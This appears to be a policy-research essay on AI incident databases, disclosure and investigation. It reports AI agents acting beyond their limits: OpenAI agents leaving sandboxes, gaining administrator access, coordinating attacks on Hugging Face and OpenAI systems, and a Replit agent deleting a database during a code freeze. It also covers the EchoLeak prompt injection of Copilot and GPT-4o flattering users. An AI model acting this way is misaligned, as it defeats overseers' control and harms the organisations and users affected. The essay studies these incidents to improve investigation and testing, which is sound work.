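These official demands rarely cited totals from incident databases, and the letters from the attorneys general, Blumenthal and the House members cited none. They used figures from within a single event instead. The attorneys general mentioned more than 17,000 "attacker actions", and Blumenthal mentioned nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German website. Both said what they were counting, so a careful reader would not mistake either figure for a number of incidents.

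CNAS also argued mainly from the break-in. Its one statistic on cheating was that models had cheated on at least one in six of the tasks they completed successfully, and it specified that these were METR's hardest tasks. Nguyen and colleagues refer to "at least a dozen" further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI. This is a cautious minimum, but they do not define what they counted as one incident.

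Politicians have been more interested in getting new totals. The House members asked how many times in the past year an internal model had taken "an action outside its authorized boundary", such as leaving a sandbox or disabling monitoring. Almost the same question, with the same examples, appears in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. The memo lists questions for Congress to ask, so the members probably took theirs from it, although both questions could have come from an earlier draft.

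The House members improved the question by asking OpenAI to separate training, evaluation and ordinary internal use. But they did not include the memo's question about how often models try to get around containment, so even a full answer might not give Congress a base rate. Blumenthal instead asked for a list and description of every incident in which agents escaped containment and did something unauthorised. That list would be harder to compile but more useful, because readers could decide for themselves which events to group together.

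Press articles are more likely to cite a database total. Mawson's article on calls for jail time opens with the 30 incidents in the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, and its search-result summary describes the companies' new safeguards as coming "after 30 incidents". Mawson gives the kinds of incident and the period but doesn't explain how the database finds its cases or what it may miss. The technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck, who called for jail time, did not mention the total in his quoted remarks. He objected to companies policing themselves, which does not depend on the number of incidents.

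Campaigners have used totals more directly. The Loss of Control Observatory, for example, called for emergency measures when it published its July count. Some news coverage of the count left out its caveats.

### What companies tell their investors

Researchers can also use incident records to check whether companies warned of the risks. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe in public filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can be liable for misleading statements in those filings.

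Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these warnings with recorded incidents:

1. They took records from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, removed duplicates and ended up with 9,001 incidents since 2016. More than two-thirds came from the OECD's automated monitor.
2. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved.
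3. Language models assigned each incident and each relevant passage in the filings to one of MIT's 24 types of risk. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages (kappa of 0.92 and 0.89).
4. For the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after them, the researchers checked whether the company had mentioned the same type of risk.

Two incidents involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, illustrate the method. In November 2024, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk and did so again afterwards, so the incident counts as "covered". The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in its filings before or after, so that incident counts as "missed".

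Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk before 44.5 percent of the 1,901 incidents and only afterwards for another 5 percent. For the remaining half, they did not disclose it at all. Companies disclosed the relevant type for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of what the researchers call social system harms, such as damage to the news media or to democracy.

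The 50 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as the same risk:

| What counts as a match | Incidents missed |
|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% |
| The same one of seven broader domains | 42% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% |

Only the last row supports a claim that companies had not warned investors about any AI harm. In the other rows, a company may have warned about some dangers of AI but not the kind that occurred. The gap between 67 and 2 percent would probably also narrow if the broader domains were used. One of those domains includes both false information from a chatbot and damage to the wider information environment, so a warning about inaccurate answers would count as a warning about both. Allmendinger and colleagues reject such matches for this reason. They seem right to, because an investor can't learn about a threat to Turkish newspapers from a warning that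 a chatbot makes mistakes.

A stricter match would raise the share of missed incidents above half, because nearly half of the valid matches rely on a general sentence about the company's AI that could appear in any filing. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Some misses may date from years when few companies mentioned AI at all. Only 12 percent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023, compared with 72 percent in 2025.

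A company can have "missed" a harm without breaking the law, because a harm to outsiders has to appear in a filing only if it could also matter to investors. Lost traffic at a Turkish newspaper, for example, may cost Alphabet very little. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore argue for "double materiality", under which companies would also disclose serious risks to other people. They add that public authorities could achieve some of the same effect by imposing penalties, because a harm that leads to large fines becomes a risk to investors.

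### Did the wording cause the response?

There is little evidence that the names given to the break-in shaped policy. CNAS called it a clear example of misalignment and recommended compulsory incident reporting. But Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced the bill that CNAS cited, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June, nearly four weeks before OpenAI admitted its role. The FTC's investigation may also have begun before the headlines about rogue agents, since it had been under way for months by the end of September, according to a New York Post report cited by Associated Press.

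Hawley gave a different reason for widening his inquiry to existential risk. He wrote to Altman that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI", according to Axios, and referred to warnings that week from researchers at Anthropic. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had just publicly resigned, accusing the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Those warnings and the break-in would probably have led to an investigation even if every newspaper had called the break-in a "security incident".

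The House letter and the think-tank memo contain similar questions, which is better evidence that wording can pass from one document to another. But those questions are about what OpenAI should count, and nobody knows whether the House members would have asked for less without the memo.

Researchers could test the effect of names by giving legislative staff the same account of the break-in and asking them to draft questions for the company. Half the staff would read an account that uses the phrase "rogue agents", and the other half would read one that uses "a failed test at OpenAI". If the wording matters as much as Nguyen and colleagues fear, staff who read about rogue agents should ask more about the model and less about the people who restarted the tests on 7 July.

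## What researchers can learn from incident records

To prevent an incident from happening again, an engineer has to know what caused it. For an AI agent, that usually means knowing what the agent did step by step, what instructions and permissions it had, which version of the model it ran on and what people at the company had decided beforehand. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that databases that rely on news articles and voluntary submissions lack most of this information.

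Even the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which was designed to record how agents fail, has large gaps. Kumar and colleagues could not establish how much tool access the agent had in any of their 487 records. In 390 of them, or 80 percent, they could not tell from the sources whether a safeguard had worked. A researcher can therefore use AIR to find cases in which an agent deleted data, but not to work out whether tighter permissions prevent deletions.

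Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need to know about the organisation as well as the software. Useful records show who approved the system, what safeguards it was supposed to have and what changed after its release, but journalists seldom see them.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from the study of human error in aviation, where investigators trace a crash back from a pilot's mistake to the airline's supervision and practices. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three kinds:

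| Kind of cause | What it covers | Example | Information that helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model | An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users | System documentation and a log of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent comes across | A customer-service agent cannot look up an order and gives generic advice instead | The user's request, web pages and emails the agent read, and the state of its tools |
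| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans to build a duplicate | The model's written reasoning and its actions |

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues define these errors as visible flaws in what an agent does, so the word "cognitive" doesn't imply that the agent has a mind.

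In the EchoLeak attack, an email with hidden instructions made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The system factor was that the software around the model neither filtered out the instructions nor stopped confidential data from leaving. The contextual factor was that an attacker could put text in an inbox that Copilot read.

The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have recognized the attacker's commands as malicious and complied anyway. Marking the source of each piece of text more clearly might fix the first problem but would do little about the second. The model's reasoning could help determine which error occurred, but Microsoft's public advisories don't include it. The advisories also don't give outsiders enough information to judge whether Microsoft's fix removed the cause or only blocked certain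 emails.

Much of this evidence is private, so Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report include the exact model version, the tools and a redacted log, while the company keeps the full logs and shows them to investigators on request. This works only if the logs still exist. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. A company that discovered a data leak six weeks after it happened might find that the best evidence had been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent can do more damage, such as when it can spend a user's money. But keeping logs longer increases the risk to privacy. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes re-identify people in anonymized data.

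Even investigators with full access to a system may not find the cause of an incident. OpenAI had everything it needed to study GPT-4o's flattery, but reported only that several changes that each seemed beneficial "may have played a part" in combination.

### An outside investigation, step by step

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can learn when a company lets them in. METR describes the terms in some detail:

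1. On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions and a period, 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose. Six questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed.
2. Three investigators spent two days at OpenAI. They had only the early set of about 285 transcripts.
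3. They wrote a private report that questioned how OpenAI had put the transcripts together. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August.
4. Their next report noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, and the investigators returned for a final two days.
5. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript behind each. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.
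6. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. It could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry, and it also commented on emphasis and tone.

METR took no fee but accepted free computing credits. It published the report with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The investigators at first took "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the message board, for a project stage, but on the last visit they learned that it was an agent's name. The agent that mostly went by that name had issued about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the report might not have identified one of the main coordinators.

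On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the internal service that agents had been misusing, which erased the agents' earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. Their agreement also excluded the message boards that agents had used since May, the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour.

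METR had wanted more than this, and a day before signing the agreement it published a proposal for investigating serious incidents, which The Decoder summarised. Under the proposal, independent researchers would lead each investigation or review it in depth, and they would look for the root cause as well as describe what happened.

| What METR's proposal called for | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
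|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype that ran about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the activity on the main message board for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing, for the same reason |
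| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The proposal allowed for a narrower inquiry to give the public basic facts quickly, and the August report fits that description. A root-cause investigation would still have to establish whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

### Independence and cooperation

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) praised the investigators but objected that OpenAI had decided "who the investigators were and what they saw". They also reported that Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because AI had done so much of the reading.

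Other critics held the inquiry to the standard of air-crash investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes under its own legal authority and writes its own reports. The critics wanted a neutral body to have similar access to AI companies and similar editorial independence, guaranteed by law if an incident was severe enough. The board needs technical help from aircraft makers, so cooperation with a company doesn't by itself ruin an inquiry, but an aircraft maker can't choose the board's questions or remove passages from its report.

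METR defends cooperating with AI companies because its work depends on good relationships with them, and a harsh report might discourage them from inviting anyone in after the next incident. METR admits that this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its claims and conclusions. That seems credible, since the report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, including agents' statements that the attack was out of bounds. The admission gives readers more reason to be wary of the report's tone and omissions than of its facts.

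This conflict exists because access is voluntary. A company legally required to admit investigators could not respond to a critical report by shutting them out next time. Jackson and Ford quote Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who similarly concluded that outsiders should not have to rely on companies to invite them or share data.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained little reflection on its decision making and safety culture. Those subjects were also outside METR's scope, so other companies can learn little from the two August reports about why OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

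In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A short inquiry can provide that information, but it can't replace an explanation of why the systems behaved as they did.

### Comparing a benchmark with real failures

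Records with too little detail to explain an incident can still show what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared AIR with InjecAgent, a benchmark from 2024 that tests whether agents obey instructions hidden in the material they read. InjecAgent pairs each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might give an agent. In each of the 1,054 resulting cases, a tool returns text that contains an attacker's command. For instance, an agent asked to summarise a product review might find that the review contains an order to unlock the user's front door.

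All 1,054 InjecAgent cases involve an attacker, but AIR contains 92 failures without one, nearly all of them harmful. In some of these, agents ran destructive commands or published things nobody had told them to publish. No outsider interfered in the Replit deletion, for example, so an agent with a perfect score on InjecAgent could still do the same.

InjecAgent also covers only three of AIR's 12 kinds of entry point, meaning the part of a system through which something went wrong. Kumar and colleagues matched 434 cases to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. They matched none to the other nine, which include consumer chatbots, multi-agent systems and agent memory stores. These matches depend on judgement, because the benchmark runs every case in the same generic test software and a literal reading would give one entry point instead of three.

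The paper's detailed breakdown shows that only 38 of the 92 failures involved generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted, though that is still far more than zero. Of those 38, 34 did real harm. Most of the others appear to involve physical machines that don't use generative AI, which InjecAgent wouldn't be expected to cover.

This doesn't make InjecAgent a bad benchmark, since it is meant to test hidden instructions, but a good score isn't evidence that an agent is safe in general. Other benchmarks have different limits. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether agents refuse harmful requests from users, so it doesn't cover an agent that does damage while carrying out a harmless request.

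Kumar and colleagues suggest filling the gap with tests that vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the chances of recovery, without adding hostile text. A test based on the Replit case could give a coding agent permission to delete a database, announce a code freeze and then make the database appear empty. Researchers could run it 1,000 times with the delete permission and 1,000 times with a rule that a person must approve deletions. Unlike AIR, these runs would produce a failure rate and some evidence about whether the safeguard works.

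The records are better for suggesting such tests than for dividing a testing budget among them, because AIR's counts depend on what people publish. The authors have a stake in the comparison beyond their employer's commercial interest, since they already use AIR to help generate their own test scenarios.

### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, using 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed, or credibly might have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

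Two researchers coded the incidents by hand. They gave each one a harm to an individual child, a harm to society and a single "failure mode", the mechanism closest to the harm, and settled disagreements by discussion. The failure modes fall into four groups:

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
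| The model's behaviour or technical performance | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and handling of data | 59 | 4% |

Safety tests mostly examine the model, but in about 85 percent of these incidents the main failure is elsewhere. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used a commercial app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards based on the user's age could not have protected them. In another case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that no single message in such a relationship has to break a safety rule, so a test that grades one reply at a time could miss the danger.

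The title overstates the evidence, however. Jiao and colleagues did not record whether any of the systems had passed a benchmark, so the study can't show that systems found safe in tests were unsafe in practice. It also can't measure how much harm model tests prevented, because a chatbot flaw that the developer fixes before release causes no incident.

Model failures are also hard to distinguish from deployment failures. Snap put a chatbot in an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this as mainly a deployment failure, but a test that told the model it was talking to a 13-year-old could have caught the problem. The coders' agreement on failure modes was only 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Researchers conventionally require more than 0.80 for firm conclusions, and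 Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failure modes provisional.

The data have other problems. Most sources are in English, the study doesn't record countries, and it includes no child's own account. About 86 percent of the incidents come from the OECD's automated monitor, which often has several entries for one event. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates but warn that related events may remain as separate records. The gap between 779 and 196 is wide enough that the main point probably holds despite these problems, but the exact shares may be inaccurate.

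### Lessons that categories hide

One of the study's examples shows the problem with assigning an incident only one failure mode. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The coders recorded a failure of the model's reliability. Yet Jiao and colleagues call the model's error ordinary and say the incident became severe because no person had to confirm the alert before armed police responded. Someone who read only the label would try to build a better detector. Adding a confirmation step would cost less, and it would also help when the better detector made mistakes.

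A cause label can look more certain than the article it is based on. When a South Korean chatbot called Luda made offensive remarks about minorities, the AI Incident Database's taxonomy of technical causes listed the cause as "distributional bias", a mismatch in the data. Ezell and colleagues note that better information could identify a more precise cause, such as a company's instructions to the people who rated a chatbot's answers, and new training data would not fix bad instructions.

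Databases that require realised harm also omit earlier warnings. On 26 June an OpenAI agent gained administrator access to the company's internal software service, apparently for the first time. No outsider had lost anything, so under a strict definition it did not count as an incident. About two weeks later, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A shared record of the June event might have prompted other companies to check whether their own agents could do the same.

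Slow harm may never produce an event that someone can report. The children's study has a category for desensitisation, in which repeated exposure makes a child less sensitive to disturbing material, but none of its 1,331 incidents are in it. That is weak evidence that AI never has this effect, because people don't file police reports or lawsuits when a child gradually becomes less sensitive. Jiao and colleagues expect incident reports to undercount subtle persuasion and growing dependence on chatbots too. Surveys that follow the same children for several years would be a better way to find such harms, and databases could then link the results to the products involved.

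### What a record should contain

The official forms each cover part of what an investigator needs. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form identifies the product by details such as its serial number and software version. The OECD's framework asks how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted. A useful record of an agent incident would combine such details with others that the cases above were missing:

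| Field | Why it belongs in the record |
|---|---|
| Exact model and software version, with recent changes | Outsiders could not tell what Microsoft's repair of Copilot had changed |
| Instructions the agent had, including any limits | A test based on the Replit deletion has to reproduce the code freeze |
| Tools and permissions | AIR's authors could not establish the level of access in any of their 487 records |
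| Trigger: an attacker, a user's request or neither | InjecAgent has no cases without an attacker |
| Safeguards, and whether each one worked | The sources gave no answer for 80 percent of AIR's records |
| Outcome: realised harm, near miss or demonstration | A record of realised harm would have left out the takeover of OpenAI's internal service in June |
| All contributing causes, each marked "known" or "suspected", with the evidence | One label hid the missing confirmation step at the Baltimore-area school |
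| Decisions by people before and during the event | Neither August report properly explained why OpenAI restarted its tests |
| Start and end dates, and links to earlier events | The harm to the Character.AI user built up over months |
| Evidence: who holds it, who selected it and what is missing | OpenAI's repair erased the agents' earlier messages |

Not all of this has to be public. A record could note that the company holds the full prompt and logs, and until what date, without publishing a customer's emails. Where nobody knows the answer, the field should be marked "unknown", as in AIR, so that readers don't take missing evidence to mean there was no safeguard.

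No one can fill in every field on the first day. The initial report on the European Commission's form covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definitive root cause goes in the final report. A database could similarly record the version, instructions, permissions and outcome straight away, while the company still has the logs, and add causes as investigators establish them. Each change should be dated, because a researcher who used the Hugging Face record in July would have seen a different motive from one who used it in September.
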